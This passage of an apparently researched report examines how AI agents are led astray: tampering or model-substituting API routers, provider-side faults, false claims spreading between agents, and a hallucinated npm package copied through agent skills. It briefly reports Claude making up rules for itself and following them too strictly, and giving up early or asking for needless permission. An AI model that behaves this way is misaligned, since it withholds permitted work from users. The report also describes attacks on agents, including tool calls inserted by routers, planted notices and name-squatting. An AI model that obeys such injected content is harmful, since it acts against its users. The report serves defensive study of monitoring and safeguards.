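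This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, for three reasons. The first is chance. If 9 in 428 routers insert malicious code, 20 routers picked at random would include none that do about 65% of the time. At the rate for paid routers, one in 28, the chance is about 48%. The 3,332 responses make the test look larger than it was, because repeated responses from a router that never tampers add little information. Wu and colleagues assume that the responses are independent when they calculate an upper limit of 0.09% on the rate of confirmed injections.

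The two groups also tested different markets. Wu and colleagues required an English interface, public prices, payment by card or PayPal, and a deposit of no more than $15. Most of the routers in the earlier study were free, and many would not have met these requirements.

Finally, a malicious router had less to gain from the second test. Liu and colleagues ran a working agent with credentials worth stealing, whereas Wu and colleagues sent single requests containing no secrets and never executed a command. Wu and colleagues note that attacks that depend on tools, credentials or longer sessions might not have appeared, and they didn't test for stolen credentials.

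The researchers did find routers returning tool calls that the request hadn't allowed. A request can include a list of tools and an instruction not to use any. In the first round, four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls despite that instruction, 24 of them from one router. A fifth returned two calls to a web search that the request hadn't offered. The official services never did either, and no router did in the second round. The 30 calls were to a dummy tool that does nothing, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the routers had added them or the model had ignored the instruction. Either way, an agent's software can't rely on the instruction and has to reject forbidden tool calls itself.

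Five routers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens and two routers reported 4,416. The routers may have counted tokens differently, or they may have added instructions for the model that the customer couldn't see.

Checking the bill against the reported tokens wouldn't reveal the inflated token counts. Six of the 20 routers let customers look up their balance, and at all six the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of the six was among the five routers with inflated counts, so its customers paid for the extra tokens.

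### A different model under the same name

A router can also pass the request to a cheaper model and keep the difference in price. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) looked for this in *shadow APIs*, its term for routers that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. The paper found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three popular ones in detail.

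Some results were far from the official ones. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three routers.

The researchers used *fingerprinting* to identify which model was answering. They sent specially chosen questions and compared the responses with those of known models. Of 24 combinations of router and model, 45.8% failed the check, and another 12.5% differed substantially from the official model. A match with another model's fingerprint is evidence of a substitution but doesn't prove it. The researchers caution against extending their results to the 14 services they didn't test.

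A person using one of these routers would struggle to notice that it had substituted a cheaper model. The response names the model, but the router can put any name there. The text is fluent and usually right, because cheaper models can answer most everyday questions. To detect the difference, the user would have to put many questions with known answers to both the router and the official service, then compare the results.

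Wu and colleagues made that comparison. For each advertised model, they chose 25 questions that it could answer and several cheaper models couldn't. One router's version of Claude Opus 5 answered 70.4% of them correctly, while the official version answered 99.2%. So a user who asked the router just one of these questions would probably have received a correct answer, even though the questions were chosen to detect a substituted model.

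They also mixed official answers with a substitute's to see how much substitution their test could detect:

| Substitution | Share of answers replaced | Simulations in which the test raised a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 for Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna for GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna for GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna for GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% |

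These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using the same substitutes. So a router that sends a quarter of its traffic to a closely related model could easily pass.

In the first round, the test flagged seven of the ten cheap real routers and two of the ten others, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). It flagged six routers in both rounds. A flag doesn't identify the cause, because changed instructions, stored answers or a stricter refusal policy can lower a score just as a substituted model can. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 conference paper, concludes that methods relying on software alone are fundamentally unreliable for detecting substitution.

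An agent is less able than a person to detect that the router has substituted another model. Someone who has used a model for months may notice that its answers have become worse, though faults introduced by the model's own provider can look the same. An agent would have to rely on the substitute itself to detect the change, and the substitute has no record of how the original model would have answered.

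### What the defences catch and cost

Connecting directly to the provider avoids anything a router could do, but also gives up the router's benefits. For people who keep the router, researchers have tested several defences. Liu and colleagues tested three that users can install on their own machines, using artificial examples they had generated. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two on three real programming tasks, inserting 400 malicious tool calls into each task. Luo and colleagues built a system of signatures, and Xie and colleagues built a router that runs in protected hardware. The figures for Liu and colleagues' defences come from *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

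| Defence | Study | Share of altered tool calls stopped or flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check that blocks by default | Liu and colleagues | 100%, but 0% when the attacker planned for it | 1.0% of harmless commands blocked |
| List of permitted sources | Fu and colleagues | 30.8–44.1% | 29.7–43.9% of blocked calls were harmless |
| Review by a second model | Fu and colleagues | 39.1–64.4% | 9.0–53.2% of blocked calls were harmless |
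| Anomaly screening | Liu and colleagues | 89.0% of plain alterations, about 50% of evasive ones | 6.7% of harmless calls flagged |
| Log of requests and responses | Liu and colleagues | None | About 1.26 KB per entry |
| Provider signatures | Luo and colleagues | 100% | 0.0167% more waiting time; the provider must take part |
| Attested hardware | Xie and colleagues | 100% of the kinds tested | About 6 milliseconds per request; the router's operator must take part |

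The two error rates aren't comparable, because Liu and colleagues report the share of harmless calls that the defence stopped, while Fu and colleagues report the share of stopped calls that were harmless.

### Checks on the user's own machine

A policy check works like the gates in Reddy and colleagues' airline tests, but uses a list of permitted sources. It blocks any command to download from a website, or install a package (ready-made code), that isn't on the list. For the invoice payment, the list would be the firm's supplier register. The check doesn't depend on what the model originally wrote, so it works equally well whether a router altered the response or the model made a mistake.

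The two tests of this idea gave very different results, mostly because they used different attacks. The attacks in Liu and colleagues' main test all downloaded or installed something from outside the list, which is what the check is designed to catch. Nearly a third of the malicious calls in the other study created or edited files instead. If a router plants a bug in the code the agent is writing, there may be no website or package to compare with the list. In a further test, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about the check and stayed within the list, and the check caught nothing. It is still useful against careless attackers. The list can also be much tighter for payments to a few dozen suppliers than for a programmer who installs new packages every week.

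A second model can review calls that no list covers. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the reviewer received a summary of the task and the agent's recent actions, and classified the next call as safe or unsafe. The results depended heavily on the reviewing model. With Kimi-2.7 Code, more than half of the blocked calls were harmless in two of the four conditions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked far fewer harmless calls. The review skipped edits to existing files, so the 49 malicious calls of that kind, out of 400, went through with every reviewer.

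The reviewer also needs its own connection to a provider. Fu and colleagues tested the built-in permission settings of four coding agents, including Claude Code's automatic mode, and these stopped none of the malicious calls. The agents sent their review requests through the same router, which could therefore tamper with the reviews too. This seriously limits how far an automated check can replace a person's approval, but only for users whose requests pass through an untrustworthy router. The researchers did not test the setting in which a person approves each action, so there is no human rate to compare with the reviewing models' 39 to 64%.

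Anomaly screening scores each tool call by how unusual or risky it looks, again without the original to compare it with. Its false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. If a router altered one call in 1,000, the screen would have an 89% chance of flagging that call and would also flag about 67 harmless ones, which is roughly 75 false alarms for each real attack it caught. Setting the screen to flag only 1% of harmless calls reduced its detection of plain alterations to 43.5%.

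A log stores each request and response with the router's address. After an incident, the user can use it to work out which sessions went through a bad router and which passwords to change. The log doesn't prevent incidents, and it can't show what the model wrote because it records only what the router delivered.

### Signatures and attested hardware

All of these checks look at the content of a tool call and guess whether it is legitimate. A digital signature answers a different question, which is whether the tool call is the one the provider sent. Email providers use a similar system, called DKIM, to show that a message really came from the domain it claims. The version that Luo and colleagues built for agents works like this:

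1. The provider takes the parts of the response that determine what the agent will do, such as the name of the tool and the account number, and puts them in a standard format.
2. It computes a signature from them with a secret key and attaches it to the response.
3. The router forwards the response. It can read the text but can't produce a valid signature for a different version.
4. A small program on the user's machine puts the same parts in the standard format and checks them against the signature, using the provider's public key.
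5. If the signature doesn't match, or is missing, the program rejects the response before the agent sees it.

The standard format matters because honest routers often rearrange a response without changing its meaning. If the provider signed the whole message exactly as sent, the check would reject many legitimate responses. In the researchers' tests on an open-source router, the program rejected every altered response and no genuine ones. It added less than two milliseconds to a response that takes ten seconds.

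The program also signs the agent's requests so that the provider can tell if the router has changed them. Otherwise, a router could raise the amount on the invoice before it reached the model, and the provider would sign a genuine tool call to pay the wrong amount.

A signature proves only where a response came from, not that it is correct. If the model writes $1,520 instead of $1,250, the provider will still sign the response. A valid signature could do harm if people thought it meant somebody had checked the payment. Signatures alone also don't stop a router from copying passwords, because the router can still read the traffic.

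Xie and colleagues' approach also deals with copying and requires nothing from the provider. Their router handles the text inside an *enclave*, a part of the processor that the machine's operator can't inspect or change. The hardware computes and signs a code that identifies the exact software running there, a process called *attestation*. The user's machine sends the request only if this code matches the one it expects. The operator can still manage accounts and billing without seeing the text.

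Attestation shows which software is running, but somebody still has to check that the software is harmless. Xie and colleagues made this easier by keeping the part that handles the text to 851 lines. In a small trial, they planted ten violations of the security rules and asked two coding agents to find them. One found all ten and the other found eight. That is a good result for a first check, but a user who relied on the second agent would have approved a router with two violations still in it. The design also assumes that the hardware is sound, and it lacks some features of commercial routers, such as shortening the text, because it must pass the text on unchanged.

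When Liu and colleagues published their study in April 2026, they knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and the Model Context Protocol had no mechanism for signing them. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, in an October 2026 revision, still treats provider signatures as something users are waiting for. Wu and colleagues also found no support for signatures in the ordinary services they tested.

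Signed records do exist at the router level. Phala, which runs a gateway based on attested hardware, issues a signed receipt for each attested request. According to its documentation, the user's software has to check the signature and the gateway's attestation, and confirm that the receipt belongs to that request and response. Finding the word "verified" in the receipt isn't enough.

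## Degraded responses that users noticed first

Responses can also go wrong on the provider's own servers, before any router handles them. In August and September 2025, three faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. The details and figures below are Anthropic's own, from *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

### Misrouted requests and badly chosen tokens

Anthropic had set up separate servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. From August 5, a routing error sent some ordinary requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. The postmortem doesn't explain why. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Follow-up requests tended to go to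 the same wrong server, so some users got far more bad answers than others. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The other two faults affected how the software chooses each token. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. On August 25, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some servers, and it occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

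The third fault could exclude the most probable token from the software's choices. The software normally picks only from the most probable tokens, and finding them requires comparing numbers spread over many chips. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and installed a workaround. It later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that used different levels of precision and so ranked different tokens highest. In late August 2025, it fixed the precision and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. After "The capital of France is", for example, the software might have excluded "Paris". Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, and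 the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests | Sign in a single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, with the fix reaching all platforms by September 18 | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour | None described |
| Nonsensical tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 (Opus) or September 2 (Sonnet) | Not published | Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors |
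| Missing top token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku) or 12 (Opus 3) | Not published | None described |

### Why the company's tests missed the faults

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the ones it always gets. Some may have had nothing to do with the misrouting, which was still rare. The company started investigating in late August, after the complaints had continued and become more frequent.

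Anthropic's own evaluations hadn't shown the decline. The company says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Noise makes small declines hard to detect. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of test questions right, but only 70% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls to 89.84%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the company would need about 550,000 questions before the fault and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls to 86.8%, and about 1,600 questions each time would be enough.

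Mixed symptoms delayed the diagnosis further. Each fault affected platforms differently, and many users saw nothing wrong, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made it harder to find examples to reproduce.

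Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Faults that produce error messages are much easier to handle. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a status page notice, reported elevated errors at 10:34 one November morning and announced a fix at 10:40. The errors may have started earlier, but the company evidently didn't need weeks of complaints to find them.

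### What an agent would have had to go on

A person reading an English answer would notice Thai characters immediately, even without knowing the subject. Code can find them just as easily, so an agent's software could check every response for unexpected writing systems, with exceptions for translations and foreign names.

In the invoice run, a Thai character in the payment amount would probably make the payment service reject the call. A wrong digit would be harder to catch because it would produce a valid payment of the wrong sum. There is some evidence that the faults reached tool calls. Willison quotes a status notice from the time saying that Opus 4.1 users might have seen "malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code" over 56.5 hours.

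An agent may well correct a visible mistake by itself, for instance by rewriting a program that fails to run. This helps the user, but it can hide the fault from the provider, because the task succeeds and nobody complains.

Answers affected by misrouting or a missing top token would usually have looked like ordinary but somewhat worse answers. As with a substituted model, an agent could detect the decline only if its software kept earlier answers for comparison.

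Repeating a request would have helped more with the token-selection bug than with misrouting. The bug was inconsistent, so a second attempt might have produced a good answer, although the agent would still have had to choose between the two answers. A misrouted request would probably have gone to the same wrong server again.

Agents also make many requests per task. If misrouting had affected 0.8% of requests independently, about a third of runs with 50 requests would have included at least one bad response. Because the routing was sticky, the misrouting probably affected fewer runs, but with several bad responses in each.

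### Later investigations

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes another period in which users noticed a decline before the company could reproduce it. This time, three changes to the software around the model caused the decline. They affected Claude Code and agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a set of ready-made parts for developers, but not programs that called the model directly.

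One of the changes shows how an agent can keep working after losing information it needs. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits and tool calls. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a feature to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn of the session as well. The agent kept making tool calls with less and less record of why. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The agent was less able than users to notice these problems because it would have needed the deleted reasoning for comparison.

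The bug had got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. It says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible. By then, according to Fortune (2026), several users had said they had canceled their subscriptions, and some complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's responses.

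Anthropic's account also gives some evidence that automated checks could find such faults earlier. Given the faulty code changes and the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, though Opus 4.6 didn't. But the company already knew these changes were bad, and it doesn't report how often the model raises false alarms about good ones. Another of the three changes, an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, had passed weeks of testing. User complaints then led Anthropic to run a broader set of evaluations, which showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

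In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team investigated its own coding agent and found several small problems but no large one that would explain a steady decline. A bug in token selection, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made answers switch language mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. The team also found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and stopped using that hardware.

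To find such patterns, the engineers checked how the share of users who kept using Codex from hour to hour varied with hardware and software versions. This share would be a weaker signal if most users were agents, because an agent scheduled to run every night keeps running even after bad answers that might make a person give up for the day.

OpenAI's investigation may have missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes tracing a problem to a security change that OpenAI released on October 1, 2025. He reported the cause, with benchmarks, on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release and well after OpenAI had published its findings. This is his own account, and it doesn't establish that the fault caused the complaints OpenAI had investigated.

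### Complaints that may have no fault behind them

User complaints are an imperfect way to detect degraded models because users also complain when nothing is wrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and that the company denied making significant changes. In a more recent forum thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one user says the model used to work for hours at its highest setting but now stops sooner. The model might have become worse, but the user may also be giving it different tasks or remembering its best runs.

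Records of many sessions are better evidence than memory, but they may not identify the cause. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), posted in spring 2026, analyzes 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude wrote the analysis from the logs. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* attributes an analysis with matching figures to Stellar Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD. The number of times a script caught Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. An agent's software could keep the same kind of count without anyone reading the responses.

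The analysis linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning. Anthropic's April postmortem identified other causes, the earliest dating from March 4, so it confirms a problem in March but doesn't explain the decline that the analysis describes in February. The February decline is hard to check because Claude had deleted the detailed January logs that would have served as a baseline.

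Asking the agent what went wrong is no substitute for such records. In November 2026, several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, partly because it admitted fault when they confronted it. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* cites software founder Drew Breunig, who objected that a model almost always apologizes after a failed session, even if its decision was right. Anthropic denied the sabotage and said that during long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them too strictly. The users' suspicion wasn't absurd, though, since iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports that the company admitted applying hidden restrictions to some requests about AI development for two days in June, affecting about 0.03% of traffic.

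### Reports from agents

The reporting channels in these accounts depend on a person deciding something is wrong. Users can type a feedback command in Claude Code or Codex, press a thumbs-down button in the Claude apps, or send Anthropic the identifier of a bad session. These channels go unused when an agent runs overnight and nobody reads its work.

Providers also publish warnings that an agent's software could read. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from October, listed the affected services before giving any cause. A firm could have its agent hold payments while such a notice is open. This helps only after the provider has noticed the problem, and in August 2025 Anthropic didn't begin investigating until about three weeks after the misrouting started.

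Agents could send reports instead, but most would be false alarms. Kraishan measured objection rates of 58.8% for plausible wrong values and 26.8% for normal results. If agents objected at those rates and 0.8% of responses were faulty, only about one report in 57 would concern a real fault.

The reports might still be useful if each one identified the server that produced the response, as OpenAI's improved feedback command does for reports from people. At the same rates, about 35 responses from each server would usually be enough to distinguish a healthy server from one that gave only faulty responses. Real degradation is probably subtler than a wrong value planted by a researcher, so many more responses could be needed.

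## Errors passed from one agent to another

Some systems divide a task among several agents, which act on one another's output as well as on tool results. One agent might read a supplier's invoice, another compare it with the purchase order, and a third make the payment. A mistake by the first can reach the other two, although either might catch it.

### What a message leaves out

When one agent passes work to another, the software copies the first agent's text into the second agent's input. The second agent usually doesn't receive the documents, searches and reasoning behind that text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss as unavoidable when agents divide work, because they have to compress their information into messages.

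Suppose the last two digits of the account number are smudged on a scanned invoice. The first agent decides that they are probably 72 and writes, "The account number ends in 72." The payment agent can't tell from this sentence that the digits were a guess or that they came from a bad scan. It may also be unable to ask, because the first agent's session may be over. Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely mention doubt in their answers, so it is often lost even before the handoff.

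An agent that reviews another's conclusion may not examine the reasons for it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Trivedi in which models read a forensic examiner's interpretation of files' last-opened times. The interpretation relied on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 stops updating those times by default. The models had the knowledge to object, but most confirmed the interpretation.

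Repetition can also make one source look like several. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) describes experiments in which honest agents sometimes kept relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it was gone. An agent that joined late would have received that evidence only from honest agents.

### Five ways to organize agents

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks came from six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and planning in the game Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same tools and total reasoning budget, so each agent in a larger team had a smaller share of the budget.

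| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the software combines their results | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
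| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column has attracted the most attention. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research site, Kim and Liu (2026) describe error amplification as "the rate at which a mistake by one agent propagates to the final result". They report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limited this to 4.4 times. A reader could easily take the first figure to mean that a team of independent agents makes 17 times as many mistakes as one agent.

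The table rules that out. The single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and the centralized teams failed 1.01 times as often.

The ratio has a limit even when a single agent rarely fails. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which still cites both figures, considers *n* agents that each do one part of a task and get it wrong with probability *p*. If one wrong part spoils the result, and errors are independent, the team's failure rate relative to one agent's is

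(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / *p* ≤ *n*

Four agents can fail at most four times as often as one. The teams in the main comparison had three or four agents, so 17.2 can't be the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's.

An early version of the paper defined the factor as a ratio of failure rates. A later revision kept the numbers but redefined the factor as an estimate, based on the text of the agents' logs, of how coordination failures compound as agents interact. It defines the ratio of failure rates separately.

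### What the factor says about a real system

The amplification factor of 17.2 is poor evidence of how often a deployed team will be wrong. Kim and colleagues also measured factual errors, and independent teams made only 4.6% more of them than a single agent. The three arrangements in which agents communicated made 22.7% fewer on average, even though their amplification factors were between 4.4 and 7.8.

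The factor doesn't predict success well either. The early version found that error amplification did more damage in tasks with more tools. After the researchers added two more benchmarks, that effect was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.33), nor was the factor's effect by itself (*p* = 0.66). They also used a single value for each arrangement across all six benchmarks.

The kind of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue and costs in parallel, centralized teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step changes the materials available for the next, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, centralized teams 28.2%, and independent teams 17.0%. Someone choosing how to arrange agents for invoices would learn more from testing arrangements on a few hundred old invoices than from the factor.

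The comparison does support the more modest claim that checking agents' work before combining it helps. Agents failed to use information they already had in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. More communication wasn't always better, though. Hybrid teams misread messages, duplicated assignments or otherwise failed to coordinate in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

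### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Unlike the studies behind these results, *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a particular false statement from agent to agent. In the instructions of the first agent in a team, the researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had supposedly moved. They then counted how many agents went on to use the notice, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

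The test covered six popular frameworks (ready-made software for building teams of agents). In five of them, the notice eventually reached every agent, including in teams where one agent was a reviewer or quality tester. It passed from one agent to the next in chains, while in teams with a coordinator it went to all the workers at once after the coordinator accepted it.

The researchers fitted a simple model to the spread. If *k* of the colleagues an agent hears from are using the false claim, the chance that the agent adopts it in the next round is

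1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*

where *β* is the chance of adopting it from one colleague. In teams where everyone talks to everyone, the best fit for *β* was 0.37. One colleague repeating the notice would thus persuade an agent 37% of the time, and three would do so 75% of the time, although all three got it from the same place. Agents rarely dropped the claim once they had it, at a fitted rate of at most 2.5% per round.

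How far a notice spread also depended on where it started. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, a notice planted with the coordinator reached 100% of agents, while one planted with a worker reached 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other. A coordinator can therefore stop most of its workers' errors from spreading, but its own errors reach the whole team.

The 100% figure is probably close to a worst case. Developers write an agent's instructions, so the agent has good reason to follow them, and an outdated notice contains little to show that it is wrong. When Xie and colleagues instead put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final result, with one exception at 46.7%. The claim usually reached the final result when the message presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix.

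Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps, the teams had produced 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. These figures measure how much work needed correcting, but not whether the later corrections failed.

### Checking claims between agents

The remedy that Xie and colleagues tested is a program that reads every message before the next agent receives it. It works as follows:

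1. A model splits the message into single claims.
2. The program compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through.
3. If a claim contradicts the record, the program blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence.
4. If the record doesn't settle a claim, the program either forwards it marked as unverified or looks it up in a reference collection, depending on the setting.

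The researchers tested three settings in three frameworks, and compared them with simply asking agents to review their own messages:

| Protection | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Mark uncertain claims as unverified | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Look up uncertain claims from coordinators and other central agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
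| Look up every uncertain claim | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The least strict of the three settings used the fewest resources and achieved most of the benefit, but not in every case. In one framework, it kept out only 58.3% of the claims presented as company policy, while the two stricter settings kept out about 85%.

Splitting messages into claims seems to matter because it lets the program remove an error and keep the rest of the message. A competing tool that judged whole messages kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of final results were both free of the claim and usable.

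Detecting errors helped little without also blocking them. When the researchers left detection on but turned blocking off, only 3.1% of final results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection. Dip and colleagues found something similar with single agents, which usually reported a count even after a warning that it was wrong.

The lookup relied on a collection of facts that the researchers had built themselves, so a firm would need its own reliable record.

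### The package that didn't exist

False claims can also spread through files that agents read, long after the agent that wrote them has stopped running. This happened with *react-codeshift*, a software package name that a language model made up.

The package name react-codeshift appeared in *skills*, text files with instructions for an agent on how to do a particular job. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces it to October 17, 2025, when someone added 47 model-written skills to the public code repository wshobson/agents, with no apparent human review. At least two of them included instructions to update old code by running react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads a package from the public registry npm and runs it. The model had apparently blended the names of two real tools that do this kind of work, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Aikido, the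 security company where Eriksen works, says nobody planted the name deliberately.

By January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories. About 100 were forks (copies of a whole repository) with the file still in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 of their own projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. A person can fork a repository without opening most of its files, so the count isn't evidence that 237 people read the command and believed it.

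Eriksen found the name because of an unrelated error message. In *npx Confusion*, he recalls running a command from a database tool's documentation in July 2025. npm returned an error because the package didn't exist, and he realized that anyone could register the missing name and publish malicious code under it. He began searching npm for other commands that named missing packages, and in December he extended the search to GitHub, where react-codeshift kept appearing. On January 14, 2026, he registered that name himself, with an empty package.

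The package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal because automated mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Eriksen attributes these 12 to agents following the skills, since downloads of such packages normally drop to zero. That is plausible, but download counts don't identify the program responsible or distinguish an agent from a person following the same instructions.

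Before January 14, an agent that ran the command would have received an error from npm because the package didn't exist. The agent could then have finished its task with another tool, leaving the bad instruction in place for the next agent. Registering the package name removed the error. If an attacker had registered it first, the command would have appeared to work while running the attacker's code.

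This case is mixed evidence that human suspicion catches such errors. Eriksen found the problem and recognized a danger that went well beyond his own failed command, but he was alerted by an explicit error, not by doubts about a plausible package name. npx prompts users to confirm before it installs a package, and Eriksen says he would have approved the missing database package without checking if it had existed. He says "everyone does" this, but offers no data.

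A simple program could have looked up every package name in the skills and reported the missing one. After January 14, the same lookup would have found the name, so Eriksen recommends also checking who published a package. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), a security audit from March 7, lists the skill's commands as jscodeshift and codemod. Someone had apparently corrected the skill by then, but that would not automatically correct copies of it.

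### When agents catch one another's errors

Kim and colleagues measured a reduction in factual errors, which shows that agents can correct one another. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where the agents produced structured figures that others could verify. But a group can also outperform a single agent just because most of its members never saw the false information.

Becker and colleagues separated these explanations. They asked three copies of the same model a question and gave one, two or all three a passage supporting a wrong answer. None of the agents was trying to deceive the others. In one version the agents debated, and in the other they answered separately and the majority answer won.

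With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting without discussion. On questions of moral judgment, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others when a vote would have overruled it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better for two of the three models, while the third benefited on only some tasks. The researchers had selected especially misleading passages, so the harm from everyday errors may be smaller.

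The misinformed agent had more influence mainly because it disagreed with the others more often. When another agent disagreed with it, that agent was no more likely to adopt its answer than the answer of any other dissenting agent.

Accurate information also spread between agents, sometimes more effectively than misinformation. On commonsense questions, giving one agent a relevant true passage produced 48 to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while misinforming one agent caused only 25 to 28% of the harm of misinforming all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and absent for one model.

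Agents that only listen to the discussion help less. *When Truth Is Distributed* found that honest agents could work out the facts by combining their separate evidence, but that one deceptive agent holding a key piece badly disrupted this. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but it left the agents more uncertain rather than leading them to the right one. That uncertainty could still be useful when agents handle a payment, if it stops the transfer and brings in a person.

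Suppose an agent reads an account number from a smudged scan of an invoice, guesses the last two digits, and passes the number on without saying so. A second agent that rereads the message can notice a contradiction in it, but can't tell that the digits were guessed. An agent that looks up the account number in the supplier register can catch a wrong guess, provided the register was compiled separately. A register filled in from the same scan could contain the same mistake.

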